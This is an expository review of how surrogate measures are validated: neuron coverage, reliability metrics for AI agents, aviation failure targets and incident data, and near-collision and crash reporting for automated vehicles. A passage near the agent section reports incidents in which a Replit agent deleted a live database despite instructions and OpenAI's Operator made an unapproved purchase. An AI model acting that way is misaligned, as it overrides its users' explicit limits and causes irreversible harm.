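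That shows that the ordering can fail on one reasonable definition of diversity. But similarity of activation patterns is only one possible definition, and nobody has validated it either. Most people would still call 10,000 different photographs more varied than 10,000 noisy copies made from 100 photographs. More experiments with Neural Coverage would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about which measure of diversity to use as the reference.

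Yuan and colleagues also assumed that a test suite that reveals more faults should have higher coverage. Kim and colleagues reject this because a single test that triggers a failure reveals a fault but covers very little, while a thorough suite of ordinary cases may cover nearly everything and find no faults. They also tested one of the orderings based on this assumption, which ranks ordinary test images above images that an attack has altered without changing the network's answers. They used a tool that imitates common developer mistakes to make 101 faulty versions of a network. The ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the altered images exposed 46. This difference violates the ordering, which allows no exceptions, but it hardly shows that altered images are generally better at exposing faults.

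In the earlier studies, Harel-Canada and colleagues counted attack images as defects, and Dong and colleagues measured resistance to such attacks. A low correlation with attack success shows that neuron coverage is a poor guide to a network's vulnerability to attacks. It is still largely untested against the other problems developers face, which include ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong, badly chosen training settings and programming errors.

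Kim and colleagues suggest building a series of test suites, each containing the one before it. Each suite is then at least as thorough as the last, without any assumption about diversity, and researchers can see how strongly each metric responds as the suites grow. They also recommend comparing metrics by the faults that tests detect, ideally real faults that developers have encountered. No comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks exists yet, so for now researchers would have to plant artificial ones. Planted faults are also a surrogate measure, and Zhao and colleagues note that researchers still dispute how well they represent real bugs, even in ordinary programs.

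## Reliability measures for AI agents and aviation practice

Neuron coverage is modelled on a single measure from software engineering. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), instead starts from the qualities that engineers in aviation and nuclear power expect of a dependable system. It turns these qualities into twelve metrics for AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking database. Developers usually report the average share of tasks an agent completes, but this average doesn't show how predictable or serious the agent's failures are. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks may always fail the same fifth, which its owner can give to a person, or it may fail a different fifth each day. Its failures may also range from misnaming folders to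 deleting them.

### The twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed standards for aircraft, reactors, cars, railways and chemical plants, and found four recurring concerns. Flight software has to behave the same way every time (consistency). Aircraft sensors have to keep working in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration (robustness). Reactor engineers model thousands of possible failures in advance (predictability). The worst failures have to be the rarest (safety). Each of their metrics runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

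| Group | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average of (edit distance between two runs ÷ length of the longer run) |
| | Resources | exp(−average of standard deviation ÷ mean), for cost, time and so on |
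| Robustness | Faults | accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Prompt | accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, over groups of tasks with similar confidence |
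| | Discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | tasks without a rule violation ÷ all tasks |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the tasks with a violation |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when two runs use each type of action in the same proportions and 1 when they have no type in common. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of actions into the other.

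Each agent attempted every task five times. A task scores 1 for outcome consistency if the agent succeeds all five times, (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Five failures also score 1, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted the metric to be independent of capability. With only five runs, the formula slightly overestimates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but would average 0.2, because some sets of five runs are lopsided by chance.

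The overall reliability score is the average of three numbers: the consistency score, the robustness score and the Brier score. Safety stays outside it, because averaging could hide a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it separately as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those tasks).

GPT-4o reads the record of each run, lists the violations and grades them by severity, and the grades become weights of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The resulting score can still hide severe damage. An agent that commits a trivial violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that does the worst kind of damage in 1% of tasks.

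The Brier score also depends more on accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intend. Suppose one agent completes 95% of its tasks and always reports 95% confidence, while another completes 50% and always reports 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures, yet their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.75. Because the Brier score makes up a third of the overall reliability figure, an agent can raise that figure just by becoming more accurate.

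### Did reliability rise with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that people find simple but take several steps of web browsing, calculation or file reading. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds under a written policy. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. They set the models' randomness setting to zero where developers allowed it. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, changed data formats and injected faults, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was in its answer.

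Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where reliability was also less closely related to accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a simulated airline with a fixed set of tools gives an agent fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does, but they note that the difficulty of the tasks or the test procedure may also have contributed.

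Progress was uneven across the groups. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their own success rates better. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, and small models often matched or beat large ones. From run to run, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. On GAIA, several models became much less accurate when the instructions were reworded with the typos and abbreviations of a real user. Newer models were also no better than older ones at predicting which GAIA tasks they would fail. This ability, called discrimination, improved on τ-bench, but for most models, discarding the lowest-confidence tasks still worked no better than discarding tasks at random.

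Most models scored close to the maximum for handling faults and data formats, but the fault test was mild. The testing tool injected a fault into 20% of an agent's calls to outside services. According to the published pseudocode, the tool then retried each failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The probability that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent would see a lasting failure in only about 2% of its calls. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do if its database were down for an hour. The high scores for faults and data formats also left most of the robustness score with little room to rise, which flattens the trend in overall reliability.

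The gap between accuracy and reliability is some evidence of discriminant validity, since it suggests that the new metrics measure more than accuracy. But scores that are noisy or near a ceiling would also fail to rise with accuracy. Task quality also affects the scores. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the 26 sound τ-bench tasks with the full set of 50, predictability was better on the sound tasks for nearly every agent, because an agent looks overconfident when it confidently solves a task but a faulty answer key marks it wrong.

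Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability, even though an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can always report full confidence. They note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Among imperfect agents with the same accuracy, it matters whether the failures are the same each time.

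### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation engineers classify a failure by its severity before they ask how likely it is. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance of the US aviation regulator, distinguishes failures with no safety effect from minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic ones. Sassofia (2023), an aviation training company, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The target of one failure in a billion flight hours (an average probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour) applies to this class. Less severe failures may be more frequent (Sassofia, 2024). The customary limits are about one in 10 million hours for hazardous failures and one in 100,000 for major ones. Because each class has its own limit, an airplane with few minor failures is not allowed more catastrophic ones, whereas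 the safety formula above does allow this for an agent.

The one-in-a-billion figure starts from an objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. If a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight hours. This target is strict but not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

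No manufacturer flies a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers argue from the design that it meets the target. Under *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the FAA guidance that the 2024 document replaced, they have to show that the aircraft can still fly and land safely after any single failure. They must also consider further failures on the same flight, unless the combination is extremely improbable. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, well within the limit. Engineers can measure one pump's failure rate by running a hundred pumps for a few months, but they have to calculate the probability that both fail.

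The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Dirty fluid could disable both pumps at once, and the FAA guidance treats such common causes separately. The guidance also describes its methods as a supplement to engineering and operational judgment, which remains the basis for showing that a design complies.

The argument from independent parts does not work for software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistake and fail on the same input. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement for civil airliners excluded software faults. Certification relies instead on strict rules for how programmers write and check the code. The Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on digital flight controls, entered service on that basis. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitting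 that the authority could not fully verify the A320's software.

### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ *T* ≈ 3 ÷ *T*.

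After *T* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*T*. To bound the rate at one failure per billion hours, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, and even with ten the expected wait is 114,000 years.

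Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could avoid the long test, for example by extrapolating from the way a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini observed the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364.

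Another possibility is to have three teams write the same program separately and take the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found many more shared failures than they would expect if failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Verifying independence at the required level would also take a test as long as the one that engineers wanted to avoid. Rabanser and colleagues see a similar problem when AI agents check one another, since models that share training data tend to make the same mistakes.

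Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same result by a Bayesian route, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer who begins with no opinion, the probability that a system survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without a failure, but will test for only a thousand, must practically believe the system can run that long before the test begins. A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success, or about an 8% chance of failure.

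Systems that receive inputs rarely can be exceptions. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore worries that engineers who follow a standard without trying to quantify reliability where they can will miss chances to reduce risk.

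### The same calculation for an agent

The rule of three applies to tasks as well as hours. If an agent completes *N* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*N*. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total.

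The tests by Rabanser and colleagues were far smaller because they were designed to compare agents. Five runs of 26 τ-bench tasks make 130 trials, so an agent that committed no violations in them could still have a true violation rate of up to 2.3%. If its five attempts at each task are nearly identical, there are effectively only 26 trials, and the upper bound rises to about 11%. The tests found that severe violations were rare, but were too small to distinguish a rate of one in 50 tasks from one in 5,000.

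Thirty thousand trials are feasible for an agent because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, which nobody can do with a flight computer. Checking the results is harder. Butler and Finelli note that it often takes longer to decide whether a program's answer is correct than to produce it, and an agent may break a rule and still reach a correct answer. A language model can judge the runs, but if it wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, it will report about 300 violations in 30,000 runs of an agent that never breaks a rule, and people will have to sort through them.

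As with any per-demand figure, the trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody knows how to convert the figure for one environment into the figure for another. An airline can describe quite well what its flight computers will encounter, but an agent with web access may meet any page, tool or instruction. The bound applies only to the version tested. After a developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool, the old trials are weak evidence, because a bad change can raise the failure rate by any amount.

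### Do aviation incidents predict accidents?

Aviation has decades of data on incidents, such as an engine fault that ends in a safe landing, which might help predict fatal crashes. If they do, aviation would offer a precedent for predicting an AI agent's rare disasters from its everyday lapses.

The obvious test is whether airlines with more incidents are also more dangerous. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) makes this comparison for major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. Its reference measure is the probability that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it, calculated by adding up the share of passengers killed in each accident and dividing by the number of flights. A crash that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2. *Measure for Measure* (Barnett,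 2007) uses the same measure to compare years instead of airlines.

| Indicator | Compared across | Correlation with death risk per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | airlines, 1990–96 | −0.10 |
| Incidents and nonfatal accidents | airlines, 1990–96 | −0.21 |
| Nonfatal accidents | airlines, 1990–96 | −0.29 |
| Serious nonfatal accidents | airlines, 1990–96 | −0.34 |
| All accidents per departure | years, 1987–2006 | −0.18 |
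| All accidents per flight hour | years, 1987–2006 | −0.13 |
| Fatal accidents per flight hour | years, 1987–2006 | 0.35 |
| Fatal accidents per departure | years, 1987–2006 | 0.41 |
| Aircraft lost per departure | years, 1987–2006 | 0.56 |
| Deaths per passenger carried | years, 1987–2006 | 0.56 |

Airlines with more nonfatal events were, if anything, slightly safer for passengers, and the correlation was more negative for more serious events. Barnett and Wang conclude that nonfatal events do not help measure current safety, although safety staff should still study each one to prevent the next. Over time, too, more events had not meant more risk. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents on major US airlines doubled, while the risk to passengers fell by two-thirds.

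*Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a review of the FAA's safety data, describes a 1988 study that found no relationship between airlines' incident rates and their accident rates. A 1990 FAA analysis found that near mid-air collisions were more common around busy airports, but had no statistically significant relationship with actual mid-air collisions. The only positive result in the review was that smaller airlines' accident rates were related to their rates of enforcement actions by the regulator, but it was unclear whether the regulator had spotted dangerous airlines or had punished airlines because they had accidents.

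The negative correlations don't prove that incidents are harmless. There are few major airlines, and with ten of them a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63, in either direction, to be statistically significant. Airlines that report their problems diligently will also have more incidents on record, which could hide a real relationship. A nonfatal accident may also show that a system works. Barnett's example is an Air Canada jet that ran out of fuel at cruising altitude in 1983. Its pilots landed on an abandoned airstrip with only minor injuries, but the event counts as an accident, just as a crash that kills everyone does.

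The larger problem is that the reference measure, death risk, ranks airlines inconsistently over time. The review of the FAA's data ranks eight airlines by death risk in three overlapping decades. A different airline ranked best each time, and each of those three was in the bottom half in the other two decades. Barnett and Wang found that USAir had by far the worst record from 1987 to 1996, with 3.53 of the 6.63 "full-loss equivalents" (the sum of the shares of passengers killed) among the large national airlines, but chance alone would produce a share that large about 11% of the time. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the other airlines'.

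Death risk per airline therefore has very low repeatability. If its repeatability were 0.1 and the repeatability of incident rates were 0.9, even a perfect underlying relationship would appear as a correlation of only √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The studies show that nobody has validated incident rates as a guide to an airline's fatal accidents, and that doing so may be nearly impossible when fatal accidents are so rare. They tested only concurrent validity, not whether incidents in one year predict deaths in a later one. Road traffic is a better place to test such a relationship because crashes and near-collisions are both much more common.

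### What the comparison with aviation establishes

The resemblance to aviation gives the agent metrics some content validity. If engineers in several industries arrived separately at the same four concerns, metrics that cover all four are less likely to miss something important than accuracy alone. Rabanser and colleagues claim little more than that, calling the metrics a working operationalization. They acknowledge that engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Measuring this requires an agreed definition of failure, a description of the demands on the system and limits on its operating conditions, and they argue that agents currently lack all three. None of the twelve metrics is a rate of failure per unit of exposure.

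The list may also be incomplete. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that adopts the four groups, argues that agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory also need tests of whether they can recover from failures and whether people can govern them. The shared names also hide differences between the fields. Aviation software must meet a consistency requirement before it flies, but agents receive a consistency score, and nobody knows how high it needs to be.

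Rabanser and colleagues report no comparison between their metrics and failures in use, which would test predictive validity. Their closest evidence is a review of three past incidents. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's approval, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They match each incident to metrics that could have given a warning, such as harm severity for Replit and compliance for Operator, and conclude that testing could have identified all three weaknesses before release. But they chose the metrics for each incident after it had happened and did not calculate scores for the three systems. With twelve metrics available, at least one will seem to fit almost any failure. A real test would check whether agents that caused no incident scored better than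 those that did.

Aviation cannot provide the missing evidence, because its billion-hour target is a design requirement that no test has directly confirmed, and its everyday indicators have not been shown to predict fatal accidents. Barnett also warns against combining flawed indicators into one index, because an average of measures with contradictory assumptions has no clear meaning. The same objection applies to the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score with equal weights. But Rabanser and colleagues say that users may choose other weights and should look at the separate metrics that matter for their purpose.

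They also suggest that organizations could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before letting an agent work on live systems. To choose a minimum, an organization would need to know that agents scoring above it fail less often in use. Software engineers require this property, called discriminative power, of a metric. The score would also have to be stable, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reports that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge.

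Agents are a better subject for a predictive study than airlines because they fail often. If an agent fails 5% of its tasks, 2,000 tasks produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. A company with 30 agents in service could score them all before release, count their failures over the next month, and check whether consistency or robustness predicts those failures better than accuracy does. Rabanser and colleagues propose a shared database of agent incidents, modeled on aviation's reporting system, but the study would also need the number of tasks each agent attempted. It would validate the metrics only for common failures, because failures as rare as one in a million tasks would produce almost no events to compare with the scores. Barnett and Wang had the same difficulty with airlines.

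## Near-collisions, disengagements and crash rates of automated vehicles

Road crashes are far more common than air crashes, but they are still too rare for engineers to evaluate a new version of a self-driving system quickly. In the United States in 2022, about 3.3 vehicles were in a police-reported crash for every million miles driven, according to the robotaxi company Waymo. An average human driver therefore has about a 72% chance of covering 100,000 miles without such a crash, so doing the same is weak evidence that a system is safe. Engineers instead count near-collisions, a surrogate measure that they can collect within days. Aviation's incident counts were hard to validate because there were so few fatal accidents to compare them with, but road crashes are common enough for a comparison, at least the less serious kinds.

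### Measuring a near-collision

The most common measure is time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed:

time-to-collision = gap ÷ (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front).

A car driving at 15 meters per second, 20 meters behind one driving at 10, has a time-to-collision of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 seconds. Researchers usually class an encounter as dangerous, or a "conflict", when the time-to-collision falls below a threshold of between 1.5 and 3 seconds. If the car behind is no faster than the car in front, the time-to-collision is infinite, so a driver following 5 meters behind another car on a motorway at the same speed counts as safe by this measure.

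A related measure, the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, is how hard the driver behind would have to brake. A common formula divides the square of the speed difference by the gap, which gives 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 meters per second squared in the example. (If the car in front holds its speed, braking half as hard would be enough, but a constant factor doesn't affect comparisons.) For paths that cross, researchers use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) notes its use at intersections, roundabouts and freeway merges. If a pedestrian leaves a lane one second before a car crosses the same spot, the post-encroachment time is one second, even if the two were never on course to collide.

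A count of conflicts can show that one junction or car has more close calls than another, but *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that it doesn't show how many crashes to expect. To estimate that, researchers have to know how often a conflict turns into a crash.

### Extrapolating from conflicts to crashes

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Traffic researchers apply it to close calls. They choose a threshold *u*, such as a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters that came closer. The excess *y* is how far an encounter went past the threshold, so a time-to-collision of 1.1 seconds has an excess of 0.4. If the threshold is strict enough, the excesses should approximately follow a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution:

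chance that an excess is greater than *y* = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ reflects the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ determines how quickly larger excesses become rarer. If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ ÷ |ξ|. A crash is a time-to-collision of zero, which here is an excess of 1.5 seconds. Researchers estimate σ and ξ from the conflicts and use them to calculate the chance of a crash, even if they have observed no crashes.

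Suppose a car has 1,000 conflicts below 1.5 seconds in a million kilometers, and σ is 0.4. The predicted number of crashes then depends on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Chance that a conflict becomes a crash | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001 | about 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.625¹⁰ ≈ 0.009 | about 9 |
| 0 (limiting case) | e^(−3.75) ≈ 0.024 | about 24 |

At ξ = −0.3, the largest possible excess is 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 1.33 seconds, so the modelled time-to-collision cannot fall below 0.17 seconds and the predicted probability of a crash is zero. With ξ at −0.2, raising the scale σ from 0.40 to 0.44 increases the predicted number of crashes from about 1 to more than 3.

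A larger sample narrows the range. If the engineers estimate both numbers from 1,000 conflicts and their estimates predict one crash, the usual formulas give a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.6 crashes. With 100 conflicts, the interval runs from almost none to nearly 60. Both intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the curve still holds at zero, where there are no data.

The extrapolation also assumes that a crash is a near-collision that went slightly further. That is plausible for an alert driver who brakes a little late, but a driver who has fallen asleep doesn't brake at all, and such crashes need not be related to ordinary near-collisions. Similarly, if an automated car's sensors miss a pedestrian, the car may not record the near-collision either, so the most dangerous failures could be absent from the data.

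### Checking the estimates against crashes

Researchers have used extreme value models of traffic for more than two decades, but *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory* (Ali, Haque and Mannering, 2023) still lists as open questions how to select the extreme events, how large a sample to collect and which conflict measure to use.

In Sweden, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) tested the method against crash records in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*. They estimated the frequency of rear-end collisions from near-collisions in a 250,000-kilometer field test and judged the result reasonable compared with an estimate from crash statistics. This is evidence of validity against a real outcome, which neuron coverage and the agent reliability metrics lack. At the US rate above, drivers would average only about half a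 police-reported crash of any kind over that distance, so the reference figure had to come from other drivers in other cars. The agreement between these two uncertain figures is encouraging, but it is a single comparison for one type of crash and doesn't show how far off the method might be elsewhere.

In a second 2017 study, *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, Åsljung and Fredriksson found that the choice of closeness measure significantly affects what extreme value theory infers from the same driving. They conclude that with the right measure, engineers can validate a vehicle's safety with less data than traditional statistics require. Engineers could identify the right measure by comparing predictions with crashes, but the method is most attractive when there are no crashes to compare them with.

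The choice of model can matter just as much. In *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues analyzed four hours of video from a crosswalk in Athens. Of the 2,844 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, only 54 passed the threshold of about one second. Four models of the same encounters gave estimates of 1.90, 0.57, 0.57 and 0.17 crashes a year, an elevenfold range. The observed frequency was 0.57.

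The two matches are probably not independent predictions. Kalantari and colleagues converted each model's risk into crashes per year in a step they call anchor calibration. All four results are about 27.5 times the corresponding risk, and the interval around one of the matching estimates is identical to the interval around the observed frequency. The researchers therefore seem to have derived the multiplier from the observed crashes. The observed frequency is also uncertain, with an interval of 0.16 to 1.46 crashes a year, which is what four crashes in seven years would give.

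Much of the newest work extends the method to new sources of conflicts. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes how Anis and colleagues (2025) calculated time-to-collision from the sensor data of automated vehicles and estimated crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. In 2026 they added near-collisions with roadside objects. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies the extrapolation to conflicts in a computer simulation of traffic. It cites studies in which extreme value models predicted crash frequency better than regression did. Using a simulation also requires validating that simulated drivers have conflicts at the same rate and of the same severity as real drivers.

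### Six measures on the same events

*Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2021) compared six measures on the same 85 rear-end events, taken from a study that had recorded ordinary people driving instrumented cars. A clustering algorithm sorted the events by how hard and how suddenly the driver braked, and put 28 in a high-risk group and 57 in a milder one. Lu and colleagues then set the thresholds of the measures so that each caught all 28 high-risk events, and compared the measures on four other criteria.

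| Measure | Danger sign | False alarms among 57 milder events | Average warning time | Change in accuracy score under sensor errors | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | below 4.5 s | 50 | 5.2 s | 0.019 | 0.2 ms |
| Deceleration rate to avoid a crash | above 0.35 m/s² | 52 | 8.8 s | 0.016 | 0.6 ms |
| Driving risk field | chance of collision 1.5 s ahead above 0.3 | 50 | 6.7 s | 0.004 | 3,226 ms |
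| Stopping-distance index (PICUD) | cars would touch if both braked to a stop | 55 | 14.0 s | 0.008 | 25 ms |
| Proactive fuzzy metric | gap too short if the car in front brakes as hard as it can | 54 | 14.6 s | 0.006 | 297 ms |
| Critical fuzzy metric | gap too short if the car in front keeps its speed | 53 | 10.9 s | 0.009 | 83 ms |

No measure was best on every criterion. Time-to-collision was quick to compute and tied for the fewest false alarms, but it gave the shortest warnings and was the most sensitive to errors in the measured speed difference. The driving risk field, which allows for random changes in the other car's speed, was the most robust but took more than three seconds to process the events. Lu and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit its use, since computing time matters in a collision warning system but hardly matters in a later safety analysis.

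The false alarms are the more worrying result. Only 34% to 36% of the events that each of the six measures flagged were high-risk. Flagging every event would have given 33%, since 28 of the 85 events were high-risk. The low precision is largely due to the calibration. In one high-risk event, both cars were traveling fast with little difference in speed, and Lu and colleagues had to raise the time-to-collision threshold to 4.5 seconds to catch it. The customary thresholds would produce fewer false alarms but miss some of the high-risk events.

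The warning times are useful only for ranking the measures, because Lu and colleagues counted from the first alarm to the end of the recording, which could be seconds after the danger had passed. The measures with the longest warnings also had the most false alarms. Only one of the 85 events was a crash, so the reference measure was how hard the driver braked, which is itself a surrogate. The study therefore tests convergent validity, and Lu and colleagues say accident data would be needed to verify their findings.

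### Disengagement reports

Near-collisions are physical events that a sensor can measure, but the best-known public figure for automated cars in the 2010s, the disengagement rate, depended on a human decision. A disengagement happens when a human driver takes over from the automated system or the system hands back control. California required companies testing on its public roads to report their disengagements and test mileage, and people used the ratio of the two to rank the companies by safety.

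The state's Department of Motor Vehicles says the reports record each company's own activity and are not a comparison between companies. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* why ranking companies by these reports fails even if every report is accurate. They identify several mismatches between what such data record and what people conclude from them.

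A construct mismatch arises when a metric counts something other than the quality of interest. A disengagement means that someone chose to take over, possibly only out of caution, so two identical cars will have different rates if one has a more nervous test driver. A company could also halve its rate by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. Software engineers would call such a metric exploitable. The rate also becomes meaningless once a company removes the test driver, because nobody is left in the car to take over.

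Comparing counts without allowing for how much each system drove creates an exposure mismatch. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tracks both the monthly count of incidents with automated vehicles and the rate per million miles. The count rose slightly and the rate fell slightly, but neither trend was statistically significant. The rate has an exposure mismatch too, because it divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

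A domain mismatch arises when systems drive in different conditions. Suppose company A's vehicles need one takeover per 10,000 miles in the suburbs and one per 1,000 miles downtown, while company B's need twice as many in both places. If A does 90% of its testing downtown and B does 90% of its testing in the suburbs, A will report 9.1 takeovers per 10,000 miles and B will report 3.8. B will appear more than twice as good as A, even though it is worse in both places. Developers choose their own test routes, so their reports can easily reflect such differences in driving conditions.

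Capture mismatches come from the way events get into the data. California's reports left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation, and the state has since changed its rules, so figures from different years aren't fully comparable. Lin and colleagues also describe a governance problem, since the company that operates the cars often defines the events, holds the logs and chooses the comparison. They propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before interpreting operational data, stating the claim, the outcome, the exposure, the conditions, how the data arise and the comparison. They have not tried this on a real evaluation.

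### The federal crash reports

Crash reports mostly avoid the mismatch between what is measured and actual harm, because a crash is itself a harm. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA issued this rule, the Standing General Order, mainly to find defects. Researchers now also use the reports to compare automated cars with human drivers, but the data need a lot of cleaning first.

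*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined 1,692 records that companies filed between July 2021 and December 2024. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that US insurers fund. The records described only 977 separate incidents, and about a quarter of these happened off public roads, involved a car under manual control or weren't crashes at all. In one, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Of the 736 crashes that remained, the researchers judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 159 (22%) to the police.

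Judging whether a crash was reportable is subjective, so Teoh and colleagues checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found such signs for 16% of the crashes coded as not reportable, 42% of those coded as "maybe" and 68% of those coded as reportable. Comparing all 736 crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers would have made automated cars look several times worse than they are. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports, which makes newer federal counts more comparable with police reports but hard to compare with older federal counts.

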